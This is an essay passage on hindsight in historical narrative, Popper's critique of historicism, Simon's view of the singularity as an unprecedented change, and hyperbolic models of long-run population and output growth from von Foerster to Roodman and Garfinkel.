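White's argument has less force against the curves themselves. Carrard shows in *History and Narrative* that much of what historians produce is not narrative in the literary sense, and he sorts this work into pictures, analyses and anthropological descriptions. An estimate of world population in the year 1000 has no plot. Somebody had to decide to count people and which century to start in, but these decisions are open to argument in a way that Mink thought the form of a story was not.

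### Known endings and lost alternatives

In 1994 two literary critics, Michael André Bernstein and Gary Saul Morson, published books on how a known ending affects the telling of events, starting from foreshadowing. Gibson (2021), in *In the Sideshadows*, gives the example of Juliet, who says soon after she first sees Romeo that if he is married, her grave is likely to be her wedding bed. Shakespeare could plant the line because he had already decided how the play would end. Nobody plants such lines in life, so any omens a historian finds in the past come from the historian. Morson, in *Narrative and freedom*, calls this backshadowing, or foreshadowing ascribed after the fact.

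Bernstein's chief concern was the Holocaust, and in particular the habit of blaming its victims for not foreseeing it. Michael Ignatieff, who reviewed Bernstein's *Foregone Conclusions* in The New Republic, writes that most French Jews concluded from the Dreyfus affair that their community had already survived the worst, the opposite of the lesson later writers expected them to draw. Bernstein wanted to defend "the reasonableness of those who made the fatally wrong guesses". He admired Robert Musil's novel *The Man Without Qualities* because the Habsburg Empire in it could just as easily have lasted many more years.

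The remedy is what Morson called sideshadowing, which means showing what else could have happened as well as what did. He placed these alternatives in a "middle realm of real possibilities", between the actual and the impossible. A history of computing written this way would include machines that worked but found no buyers, and the reasons it was sensible to build them. Gibson finds the same approach in forecasting. In the summer of 2021, epidemiologists at the University of Washington projected several possible outcomes for Covid-19 in the United States and said which choices led to each. They expected cases to level off at about 300,000 a day, but added that the number could be about a tenth of that if everyone wore a mask.

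Hack, in *Reading for the Foreshadowing*, thinks both critics are unfair to foreshadowing. He argues that a reader who notices it remembers that an author has arranged the events, and may become more aware that life isn't arranged that way. He also points out that Bernstein complains of stories that are too seamless while condemning a technique that makes the seams visible. These are good points about novels, but they do less to defend foreshadowing in history, because Hack's defence depends on novelists not having to make claims about reality, which historians always do.

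Sideshadowing, which considers what else might have happened, needs evidence that its alternatives were possible, because anyone can imagine an alternative. Even real alternatives might have led to the same outcome. If there were several routes to a steam-powered economy, the failure of one would have changed the names in the story but not its direction.

### Late descriptions that are true

In a passage that the blog ayjay quoted in June 2026, Morson and Julio Ottino warn that AI systems can make past outcomes look inevitable. They say the result is "not necessarily false, but it is selective".

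The philosopher Noël Carroll pressed this distinction against White in *Interpretation, History, and Narrative* (1990). White argued that historical narratives are partly fictional because historians select some events and leave out others. Carroll replied that selecting events does not mean inventing them. A railway map leaves out the rivers, but the railways on it exist. White's inference would hold only if a true account had to be a complete copy of the past, a standard no description meets. If Newcomen's engine contributed to later engines, a historian who connects them is reporting a connection that existed before anyone wrote about it.

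A description can also be true of people who could never have given it themselves. In Van den Akker's example from the *Odyssey*, Telemachus leaves the armoury door open and his enemies arm themselves. "Telemachus armed the enemy" fairly describes what he did, though he didn't intend it. Historians of technology need the same distinction between what people brought about and what they intended. Gutenberg may have sped up the growth of knowledge for centuries, but he was not trying to bring about the computer.

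*What did Danto show?* takes the realist side more generally. It points out that descriptions available only in hindsight are common in science and give no new reason to doubt that science describes the world. Astronomers have found black holes in old photographs whose makers did not know what they had photographed, but the black holes were already there. The paper concludes that Danto's cases have little practical importance, since everyone already knows that an explanation must wait if the outcome is still open. That may be true for historians, who can wait, but it is less true for forecasters, who want to know about an outcome while it is still open. By the paper's own account, more research into the present would not help them say what it will turn out to have started.

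The two kinds of lateness also separate claims about acceleration from claims about a singularity. If world population grew faster between 1500 and 1700 than between 1000 and 1200, that difference was a fact by 1700, although nobody had the figures, just as the valley was glacial before Darwin understood it. "The singularity began in the eighteenth century" is more like a statement about a new species made on the day two populations separate, because its truth depends on what happens later. The hindsight argument therefore gives a reason to withhold the description "approach to a singularity", but not to reject the acceleration as unreal.

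The American philosopher David Carr went further than the other realists in *Narrative and the Real World* (1986). He denied that events have no shape until a historian supplies one. Following Edmund Husserl, he argued that people experience the present only against a background of what has just happened and what they expect to happen next. White took reality to be a bare sequence of unconnected moments, but Carr considered that sequence the real fiction, since nobody has ever experienced one. Action has still more structure. Somebody who sets out to do something is in the middle of it until it succeeds or fails, and its means and ends already give it something like the beginning, middle and end of a plot. Agents also view what they are doing as if looking back from the end they hope to reach. In Carr's account, the historian refines a view that the agents already had.

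Van den Akker is not persuaded, because people can imagine looking back on their actions but cannot know the consequences in advance, as a narrator does. The suspense and irony of a story depend on that difference in knowledge. In a passage that nLab quotes from his book *Time, Narrative, and History*, Carr agrees with Mink that narration creates meaning, but adds that it does so in the course of life and not only afterwards in books.

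For long-run history, the disagreement depends mostly on scale. Newcomen had a project, and he would have recognised the shape of its story. Carr extends the idea to communities, which tell themselves where they have come from and where they are going. But no community stretches from the first farmers to the semiconductor industry, and the first farmers were not partway through a project that computers completed. Carr's argument supports narratives about people with a shared purpose, so it gives no reason to find a direction in ten thousand years of history without one. It may apply to the recent past, because some people have set out to build machines more intelligent than themselves since Good and Vinge wrote. A history of their efforts would have the shape of an action, whether or not they succeeded.

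### Popper on knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher of science Karl Popper made an argument about the future rather than the past. By "historicism" he meant the belief that social scientists can discover laws or patterns of historical development and use them to predict the course of history. He set out his refutation in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that no scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. He concluded that there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicists therefore cannot achieve their aim.

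The argument depends mostly on its second step. Anyone who could state today the theory that physicists will discover in 2060 would already have discovered it. Popper also claimed to have a formal proof. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on his argument, quotes his summary that no predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. This claim covers only a predictor's own results, so it does not rule out one predictor foreseeing the results of a weaker one.

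Popper accepted some social prediction, and he said that people could still test economic theories by their predictions. His refutation concerns predictions of what people will know, and many forecasts don't involve that. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what the inventions will be. Likewise, someone can extrapolate the falling price of computation without knowing how the next chip will work.

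Popper made a different argument against extrapolation in the body of the book. He distinguished laws, which hold wherever their conditions are met, from trends, which occur in a particular place and period and last only as long as the circumstances that sustain them. His example was population growth, and he warned that a trend that has lasted for hundreds or even thousands of years may change within a decade. World population growth peaked in 1968, eleven years after the book was published. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is a trend in Popper's terms. Kurzweil could still defend it as a conditional claim that computing will keep getting cheaper as long as certain circumstances last, but he would then have to say what those circumstances are and why they should last until 2045.

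Trend extrapolation and prophecy both face problems, for different reasons. Popper used "prophecy" for a prediction of an event that people can do nothing to prevent, such as a typhoon. A "technological prediction" tells them what to do to get a certain result, such as how to build a shelter that will survive the typhoon. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* applies his critique to the singularity and places speculation about it in a border zone between prophecy and technological prediction. It argues that speculation belongs there because people regard the singularity both as a product of human ingenuity and as a sign of permanent limits on human reason. After looking at novels by Iain M. Banks and a story by Bruce Sterling, it concludes that imagining life among superior intelligences calls for more scepticism about people's ability to understand their own history than even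 Popper allowed.

"Border zone" is a fair description of the literature as a whole, but individual claims can usually be placed on one side or the other. Good's intelligence explosion is a conditional claim about what would follow from building an ultraintelligent machine, and nothing in Popper shows that it is false. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is a prophecy based on a trend, so the argument about trends applies to it, and his detailed accounts of life after 2045 depend on discoveries that nobody has made. Vinge agrees with Popper to the extent that he said people cannot know what comes after the singularity. But Popper's argument held in 1500 just as it does now, so Vinge must also claim that superhuman minds would make the future much harder to predict than it has ever been.

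Some writers think the charge of prophecy misses the point. The Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) compares Kurzweil's forecasts to science fiction, which is valuable for what it reveals about its writers' view of human nature, and argues that asking whether the forecasts are accurate misunderstands what a prophecy is. This would be a good defence of a novelist, but Kurzweil gives dates and supports them with graphs. Perone, in a blog post that accuses singularity forecasters of a new historicism, accepts personal predictions and objects only when people claim they are scientific.

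### Why a true story can be a poor guide

A historian's account can be accurate in every detail and still provide very little evidence about what comes next. Suppose that sixty-four rival techniques are in use in 1900, and that half of the survivors disappear by pure chance every ten years, leaving one in 1960. A historian who traces that technique back to 1900 correctly finds that it won all six of its contests. Yet if it now meets a new rival on the same terms, its chance of winning is one in two. Its record looks like steady progress because the historian chose it for having survived.

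Suppose instead that the historian had picked one technique in 1900, before any of the contests, and that it won all six. A technique no better than its rivals would have only a one in sixty-four chance of doing that, so the record would be some evidence that this one was better and might go on winning. The events are the same in both cases, but the forecast should differ because this time the historian chose the technique without knowing the outcome.

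A chain of inventions that ends with the computer is like the technique picked in 1960, and it would look just as purposeful if it had come about through a series of accidents. World population is closer to the technique picked in 1900. Someone still had to choose to count people, but the count includes those whose tools and institutions left no successors, and its growth rate could have fallen as well as risen. If that rate did rise over thousands of years, that is much better evidence of a direction than any line of famous machines, though by Popper's argument it would still be a trend, and it could stop.

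## The singularity as an event without precedent

Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a historian and theorist of history at Bielefeld University, thinks that most modern history depends on having a subject, such as a nation or humanity as a whole, that remains recognisable even as it changes a great deal. Similarly, a count of world population can span ten thousand years because there are human beings to count at both ends of that period. The singularity, as people picture it, would bring a different subject into the world. Simon argues that the history of humanity could not simply carry on into the history of whatever came next.

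### One subject that stays itself

Simon takes his account of modern history from Reinhart Koselleck, a German historian who studied how concepts changed between about 1750 and 1850. In that period the German word *Geschichte* lost its plural sense and came to mean the whole course of human affairs. Koselleck called the new concept a "collective singular" because it gathered all the separate histories into one.

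*The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity* (Simon, 2018) adds that a single history needed a single main character, and that philosophers supplied one by inventing "humanity". Kant wrote in 1784 that people's natural capacities could develop fully only in the species, not in the individual. Marx's story ended in a classless society and Comte's in a scientific one, but in both, humanity was still the character that developed. Postcolonial and feminist scholars later objected that this supposedly universal character was Western and male. Simon observes that the prospect of superhuman machines revives the idea of a universal humanity, because a threat to everyone makes everyone a single group again.

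Philosophers of history call the thing whose history is being told the central subject. Simon (2018) explains in *(The Impossibility of) Acting Upon a Story That We Can Believe* that a history of X must be about something identifiable as X at every stage. France in 1900 had little in common with France in 1500, but a historian can trace how one became the other. Simon calls this a change in the condition of a subject. By "unprecedented change" he means a change of subject, in which something appears that has "no origin and no past condition from which it could unfold". The singularity is his best example. He also includes nuclear war and runaway climate change, though these fit the definition awkwardly, since human extinction would end a subject without producing a new one.

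Simon still wants to think about such changes historically, so he proposes a "disrupted singular" alongside Koselleck's term. History remains singular because there is one overall process, but that process is a series of subjects, each superseding the one before, so no single subject develops throughout it.

*History Begins in the Future* (Simon, 2018) explains that "unprecedented" refers to "our perception" of a change and not to the change itself. Simon writes in his 2019 book that whether a singularity will actually take place "is not a question that matters" for his argument. He compares people who now expect one with nineteenth-century utopian socialists, who acted on their belief in human perfectibility whether or not people were perfectible.

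Evidence that people don't see the future as cut off from the past would refute Simon, but the failure of every AI company would not. His own evidence consists largely of films such as *Her* and *Ex Machina*, Elon Musk's 2014 tweet calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and experiments that made the news, including one in which a small robot worked out from hearing its own voice that it hadn't been muted. These examples show that the subject was popular, but not how many people see the future as Simon describes. Arlinghaus, in *Tomorrow is the Question*, draws on Simon's work but holds that people still see the future as open, as they have throughout modern times, and give it definite shape by looking to the past.

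Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds, are an even more awkward case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the best known, traces the movement to the rational humanism of the Enlightenment. Simon replies that transhumanists misunderstand themselves, because they promise both to improve the human condition and to leave it behind. The inconsistency is real, but if his claim is about perception, it should matter a good deal that some of this future's keenest supporters perceive it as a continuation.

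### Histories that tame the new

Simon complains that when something unfamiliar appears, historians look for its antecedents and fit it into a long development, which makes it seem like the latest form of something old.

Simon's main example is the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch defined by human influence on the planet. In *The History Manifesto* (2014), the historians Jo Guldi and David Armitage described a debate over when its effects began. The candidates were the steam engine 250 years ago, the rise of farming five to eight thousand years ago, and the spread of human hunters, along with animal extinctions, eleven thousand years ago. Simon thinks telling delegates at the 2015 United Nations climate conference that they had been living in the Anthropocene for eleven thousand years would have been of little use. In *Why the Anthropocene Has No History* (Simon, 2017), he argues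 that the further back historians look for an origin, the more the present crisis seems like business as usual. He makes the same complaint about scholars who respond to the current excitement over robots with histories of medieval automata.

The continuity argument is an almost pure case of domestication, because it treats superintelligent machines as the latest part of an old trend. Someone who fears losing control of a machine next year learns from it only that people have always felt something like this.

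But Simon's charge is about how a history affects its readers, and that doesn't show whether the history is true. Suppose a river has been rising for three weeks and will flood a town tonight. The three-week history is accurate, and residents who hear it have more reason to leave. A long history reassures people only if someone adds that the next stage will be much like the earlier ones. Kelly needs that assumption, and his own concession about phase transitions shows how weak it is. Erden's history goes back to the beginnings of evolution without making that assumption.

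Historians have given Simon a mixed reception. Riebeling (2021), in *Strange Futures, New Subjects*, called his book "groundbreaking". Simon believes that historical understanding starts with a shock, as when a document in an archive makes no sense to its reader. Hauber (2021), in *The Theoretical Past*, objected that much research is more mundane than that, and that Simon should have engaged with environmental historians, given his interest in the Anthropocene. The second objection seems right, since environmental historians are the people most likely to know how slow causes produce sudden changes. Simon does not want to abolish stories of gradual development. He thinks movements for emancipation still need them, and in *Public History Weekly* in 2021 he allowed that they may not be "completely useless" even for climate change.

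### Where a new subject comes from

Taken literally, the claim that machine intelligence has no origin is false. Simon himself dates the start of AI research to the 1950s. If someone builds Good's ultraintelligent machine, historians will be able to read its designers' notes and study the weaker machines that came before it.

He must mean something narrower, that the machine would have causes but no earlier self. A child has parents, and their lives explain how the child came to exist, but they are not the child's early years. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't stop anyone from telling the story. Biographers often begin with the parents. Historians of life trace one species to another by descent over hundreds of millions of years, though no species lasts the whole time.

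Simon resists the comparison with evolution, arguing that people who describe transhumanism as "directed evolution" make it part of the story of human progress. That may be true of people who think evolution was heading towards humans. But evolution in Darwin's theory has no goal or central subject, so it provides continuity without the kind of development Simon objects to. When he writes that there is "only change without continuity" between humanity and its successor, he rules out continuity through that kind of development and assumes there is no other kind.

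Whether a superhuman machine is a new subject also depends on which subject the historian chose. In a history of humanity, it is new. But Bostrom defines existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", a phrase he chose to avoid the word "human", and in a history of that subject the machine would be a late stage. In a history of calculating devices, it would be a later stage still. A historian can have good reasons to prefer one of these subjects, but nothing about the machine determines which one to choose.

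Simon's argument is weakest for human enhancement, one of the routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge listed. Simon cites the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who thinks radical enhancement would probably create beings outside the human species. But someone who improved her memory a little every year would still remember her childhood, even if she no longer belonged to the species.

### A series of breaks

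Simon recognises a difficulty in his own position, since nobody can make sense of something unlike everything they know. Even an unprecedented event therefore needs some connection with the past. He responds by treating unprecedented change as a kind of event that has happened before. He writes in *History Begins in the Future*, "When the future is unprecedented, the past has to be unprecedented too."

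This brings Simon closer to Kelly. Kelly sees a single acceleration and Simon sees a series of ruptures, but on either view the next great change is not the first of its kind.

Simon can answer that a precedent for a kind of event doesn't show what the next such event will bring. A town that has recorded five earthquakes has precedents for a sixth, although the earlier ones did not develop into it and the records don't show which street will collapse. But an engineer can use those records to estimate how often earthquakes come and how strong they tend to be. A long list of past ruptures would allow similar estimates, making the next rupture less mysterious than Simon supposes.

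He has no such list, and his examples of past ruptures are much smaller. One is the campaign to remove statues of Cecil Rhodes, whose supporters, in his view, refuse to count the people who put up the statues as "us". Another comes from the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that human rights were an invention of the 1970s rather than a late form of Greek or Christian ideas. In both cases, the species stayed the same. The only candidate for an earlier change on the scale of the singularity is the rise of humankind, which Vinge offered when he said he had only analogies to go on, and even humans had ancestors.

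Simon's more recent position is easier to defend. In the interview *Runaway futures, technology and the collapse of understanding* (Simon and Narita, 2020), he describes gradual historical development as only one of several kinds of change happening at once. On this view, the price of computing could fall smoothly for decades while some machine crossed an unprecedented threshold.

### How far anyone can see

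Simon says he is describing perceptions, but he sometimes makes a stronger claim. He writes in *Acting Upon a Story* that human reasoning is "by definition unable to assess greater-than-human intelligence". A survey of films and tweets could not establish this, because it is a claim about what people can know.

It doesn't follow from the definition either. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can check that 83 times 97 is the answer, so people can assess some results that they could not have produced. Similarly, a weak chess player cannot predict the moves of a program that always beats him, since otherwise he could play as well as it does, but he can predict that it will win because he knows what it is for. If it might have been built to lose, or to arrange its pawns in a pattern, he could not predict the result. People could not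 predict the details of what a superhuman machine would do, but they would be unable to predict the outcome only if they also didn't know its aims. Learning its aims is a separate problem, which they might be able to solve beforehand.

Kelly objects that any such limit is relative to the observer. This is true, but a limit can depend on when the observer lives or on the observer's abilities, and only the first kind recedes as time passes. Kelly's medieval farmer could probably have learned an office job in a few years, whereas no amount of exposure would enable Vinge's flatworm to understand opera. If superhuman machines left ordinary people in the flatworm's position, the limit would be relative to human ability and would still have a definite date.

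The difference also makes the claim falsifiable. If unenhanced people could follow a patient explanation of events ten years after such machines arrived, those events would have been unforeseen only in the way that most of history was.

David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University, takes a position between the two. Roden (2011) argues that people may in principle be able to understand posthuman beings, but only once those beings have begun to appear. This is more cautious than saying that they would be incomprehensible forever, which nobody could prove in advance without already knowing a lot about them. Simon seems to prefer the bolder view. Bielefeld University's *Recent Publications* lists his 2022 chapter "Why We Can't Know Anything about a Truly Posthuman Future".

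If that title were literally true, it would undermine Simon's reason for attacking domestication. He wants people to recognise unprecedented threats so that they can act to avert them, but somebody who knows nothing about what a superhuman machine might do has no grounds for thinking that any given precaution would make disaster less likely. Roden starts from a similar ignorance, which doesn't by itself justify his nearly opposite recommendation either. He argues that people who want to understand and evaluate posthuman life have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves.

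Forecasting records are part of the evidence on whether there is a fixed barrier ahead. Suppose forecasters can answer some standard set of questions better than guessing, but only up to twenty years ahead. Popper's argument about future knowledge gives a reason to expect some such horizon at every date. Now suppose there is also a singularity in 2045, beyond which nobody can forecast at all.

| Date of forecast | Furthest visible year, no singularity | Furthest visible year, singularity in 2045 |
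|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2005 | 2005 |
| 2005 | 2025 | 2025 |
| 2025 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 2035 | 2055 | 2045 |
| 2040 | 2060 | 2045 |

The two columns are identical until 2025. Kelly is right that people in every century have been unable to see into their future, but this would be true whether or not a singularity was coming, so it isn't evidence against one. A horizon that came a year closer every year would be evidence of a fixed barrier. If change merely sped up, people might see ten years ahead instead of twenty, but the latest date they could see would still move forward.

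Neither Vinge nor Simon measured anything like this. Vinge comes closest to describing a shrinking horizon when he remarks on the difficulties of science fiction writers, but his remark is evidence of how confident the writers felt, not of how often they were right.

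## Population and output over the long run

Nobody kept a record of how far ahead people could see, but scholars have long tried to estimate how many people were alive. For their half-joking forecast of 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his two co-authors at the University of Illinois gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a formula to them:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

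*N* is the number of people alive in year *t*, and 2026.87 is 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion. The exact day was never a serious prediction, since the date had a statistical error of five and a half years either way. The physicist Victor Yakovenko points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

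The reasoning behind the formula was more serious. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does among fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster's team argued that people differ because they can communicate and form coalitions, and a large enough coalition is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would be better at keeping its members alive, so its growth rate would rise with its size. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster used the equation to get attention.

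### Thirty years on the curve

The formula divides 179 billion by the number of years left until 2026.87, raised to the power 0.99. In 1960 there were 66.87 years left, which gives a population of about 2.8 billion, close to the true figure of about 3 billion. In 2020 there were 6.87 years left, which gives about 27 billion, when roughly 7.8 billion people were alive.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Population (billions) |
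|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For three decades the population was larger than the formula predicted. James Serrin published a note in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?", in 1975, and Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says the population began to fall behind in about 1993, and that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula had been more accurate than many demographers' projections.

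The growth rate began to fall much earlier. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, plotted the reciprocal of the growth rate, which falls to zero along a straight line if growth is hyperbolic. The data followed such a line, which would have reached zero in 2026, until about 1966, after which growth slowed. Yakovenko plotted the reciprocal of the population and found that the data departed from a straight line only after 2000. The dates are compatible because the population was above the formula's figure when growth began to slow, and the formula took nearly thirty years to catch up. In 1987 its figure was still slightly too low, two decades after hyperbolic growth had ended.

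Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Women had an average of 4.97 live births each in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures. Von Foerster's team had proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady through measures such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. They calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half. The birth rate has since fallen to slightly under half its 1960 level, mostly without such measures. One common explanation among economists is that new technology made schooling more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and educate them better. If so, technical progress, which had once helped population grow, began to slow its growth, an effect the 1960 formula did not allow for.

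Yakovenko offers a more mechanical explanation. On a hyperbola, a population needs less and less time to grow substantially as the singularity approaches. He argues that this time cannot fall much below a human lifespan, so the curve had to break around now. But a lifespan is not much of a barrier, because several countries have sustained growth of 3 percent a year for decades, a rate that doubles a population in 23 years.

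Yakovenko also replaced the singularity with a forecast that the population would peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The forecast already looks doubtful. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) uses United Nations figures, which run slightly higher than the World Bank figures Yakovenko used. They put the population at about 8.23 billion in 2025 and rising to 9.66 billion by 2050, with annual growth falling from 0.88 to 0.49 percent. Zaccone and colleagues fitted an equation to this projection and found that the effect of population size on the growth rate was negative, the opposite of what von Foerster had assumed.

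### Before 1700

The 1960 formula also fits the early centuries badly. It gives 95 million people for the year 1 and 126 million for the year 500. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues find that the population stayed around 200 million for more than five hundred years in Roman times. They date hyperbolic growth only from about 1680.

Yakovenko agrees that the steep curve began around then. He finds that the population grew exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, taking about 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. Growth then gradually sped up, along a curve that would have become infinite in about 3130. Around 1700 the population moved to a much steeper curve, with a singularity in 2030. If it had stayed on the earlier curve, there would be about 0.8 billion people today.

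This undermines the claim that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years. If Yakovenko's curves are right, a well-informed observer in 1690 would have calculated a date around 3130, and observers in the next century would have had to bring it forward by 1,100 years. Such predictions neither recede steadily, as Kelly describes, nor converge on one date.

Yakovenko finds steady exponential growth in the earliest period, but Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues find acceleration until about 5500 BCE and then steady growth for nearly four thousand years. They also find steady growth from about 1100 to 1680, when Yakovenko finds accelerating growth. Both papers used published estimates of the same population, which suggests that the estimates are not good enough to settle the shape of the curve before 1700.

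### More people, more ideas

Economists have tried to explain why growth might depend on the size of the population. In 1993 Michael Kremer combined two old ideas. One is Malthus's, that population rises until income per person falls back to subsistence. The other is that more people have more ideas, and one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it.

Suppose that land is fixed and that output is *A*·*P*^*α*, where *A* is the level of technology, *P* is population and *α* lies between zero and one. Income per person is then *A*·*P*^(*α* − 1). If population always adjusts to keep income per person at subsistence, *P*^(1 − *α*) must rise in proportion to *A*. So technology has to grow at (1 − *α*) times the growth rate of population. Now suppose that each person has the same small chance of improving technology, which makes its growth rate *c*·*P* for some constant *c*. The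 growth rate of population is then

*g* = *c*·*P* / (1 − *α*).

A population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. This is hyperbolic growth with *B* equal to 1, where *B* measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the level reached.

Kremer assembled a population series going back a million years and compared growth after each date with the population at that date. One of his estimates of *B* was 1.03, and another, for the years up to 1960, was 1.22. These results fit the theory well, but Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, found a flaw in the statistics. Kremer treated the random error in each period's growth as if it had no effect on later growth, but in a hyperbolic process, a plague that kills a third of the population also slows growth in the centuries after it.

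Roodman therefore built a model in which shocks arrive continuously and feed into later growth. Loosely, the growth rate of world output at any moment is

*s*·*Y*^*B* + *δ* + a random shock,

where *Y* is output, *s* is a constant and *δ* allows for the decay of what people have built or learned. For output since 10,000 BCE he estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Leaving decay aside, a tenfold rise in output makes the growth rate about three and a half times as high. When he ran the model forward from 2019, half the simulated paths became infinite by 2047. The chance that output would never do so was about one in 10^69, which Roodman takes as a sign that the model leaves something out.

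He looked for what the model leaves out by comparing each observation with the range the model gave for it. Fitted only to data up to 1700, the model gave about a one in ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. That alone would be unremarkable, but the observations for 1870 and 1913 were even higher within their ranges, and those since 1960 have been progressively lower within theirs. Independent shocks should not produce long runs in the same direction. The model therefore misses both the suddenness of the Industrial Revolution and the steadiness of growth since.

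The estimated date also moves as data are added. Roodman's median date was 2031 when he stopped the same series in 2000, and 2047 with data up to 2019. Nineteen more years of data thus moved the estimate sixteen years later, much as one would expect from Kelly's mirage, though this is only one comparison and each date has a standard error of several years. Bellina and colleagues mention an earlier fit, to output per person, that gave 2005. They consider its closeness to the 2008 financial crisis a coincidence.

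Growth in the richest countries has been steady. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that one theory can explain both this steadiness and the earlier acceleration. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop ended when richer people began to have fewer children. On this account, growth could accelerate again if something else took the place of the additional people, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible candidate.

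### One curve or several

In 2000, the American economist Robin Hanson proposed a different pattern, in which two million years of world output formed a series of exponential growth modes, each much faster than the one before. He estimated that output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years under industry. The world economy has never sustained growth as fast as that last estimate, and output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

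A sum of exponentials speeds up without ever becoming infinite. If one part of an economy doubles every thousand years and another, initially a millionth of its size, doubles every fifty, the smaller part makes almost no difference for centuries. It catches up after about 1,050 years, and the growth rate of the whole economy then rises towards the faster rate. So Hanson did not have to assume that anything new happened at the transition. In his model, as Roodman points out, the growth that led to industry was already under way among our ape-like ancestors, at a level too low to notice.

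In 2020 the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that a few separate accelerations fit the record at least as well as a single hyperbola. He fitted a curve to population before 1700 and found that *B* could lie anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.5. Since that range includes zero, which means exponential growth, the data gave him no good reason to think that the growth rate had been rising before industrialisation. He also thought that the surge after 1500 might owe a lot to a single event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas. He favoured a less tidy alternative than Hanson's. He suspected that growth within each era was irregular, under a rough upper limit that rose when people took up farming and again when they industrialised.

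Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* is 1, although any value above 0, including Roodman's own 0.55, leads to a singularity. Roodman is right about the mathematics, but Garfinkel's range for the years before 1700 includes zero as well as many positive values, so this part of the record does not settle the question.

Roodman also replied that growth in episodes would not make the future calmer. If the next jump were as large as Hanson's last two, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Another jump could then follow within weeks, and a series of such jumps would be much like a singularity. This shows that the episodic pattern allows another jump, but not that one is likely. Three growth modes give only two jumps to extrapolate from, and Roodman himself put significant weight on the possibility that all the episodes are over.

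Paul Christiano, who had also objected to Felten's claim about exponential growth, thought the dispute made little practical difference because growth had accelerated often enough for people to take another acceleration seriously, whether the past ones came in a few bursts or at random. He also tested the idea that growth was constant between the start of farming and 1700. If the world grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate would have multiplied it 13,000 times over the previous ten thousand years. Nobody thinks it grew nearly that much, so growth must have sped up. But he noted that almost all the important error is in the later period. If the world only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives about hundredfold growth in the earlier period, which is much more believable.

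World totals may obscure abrupt changes in regional growth. Garfinkel collected radiocarbon studies in which archaeologists use the number of dated remains as a rough guide to population. These studies suggest that farming brought separate surges in different regions. If ten regions each jumped to a faster growth rate, five hundred years apart, their combined total would speed up gradually over several thousand years.

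### Where the ancient figures come from

Everyone in this dispute relies on estimates rather than counts. For the distant past, a typical method is to multiply the area people lived in by a guess at population density. The ecologist Edward Deevey assumed 85 million square kilometres and 0.012 people per square kilometre for 300,000 BCE, which gives about a million people. Another author, writing in 1984, assumed 34.5 million square kilometres and 0.28 people per square kilometre and reported half a million people, although multiplying those figures gives about 9.7 million. When Roodman wrote to him, the author readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake.

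Published figures for later dates agree better, and rarely differ by more than 30 percent. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the compilers copied and adjusted one another's numbers. Many of the figures go back to a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which Kremer and Roodman both used.

Timothy Guinnane, an economic historian at Yale, attacked this practice in 2023. He argued that many of the atlas's figures are little more than guesses and do not reflect research since 1978. His most damaging criticism is that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a place's population from their view of its economy. Someone who then uses the population figures as evidence of economic growth is relying on the compilers' opinion of the economy. Guinnane also objected to their rounding, because the resulting errors are not the random kind that standard statistical methods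 can allow for.

This weakens the case for treating population as a measure free of hindsight. Unlike a census from 1700, an estimate somebody made in 1978 from a general view of how civilisation developed involves hindsight, because that view already contained the story the estimate is used to test.

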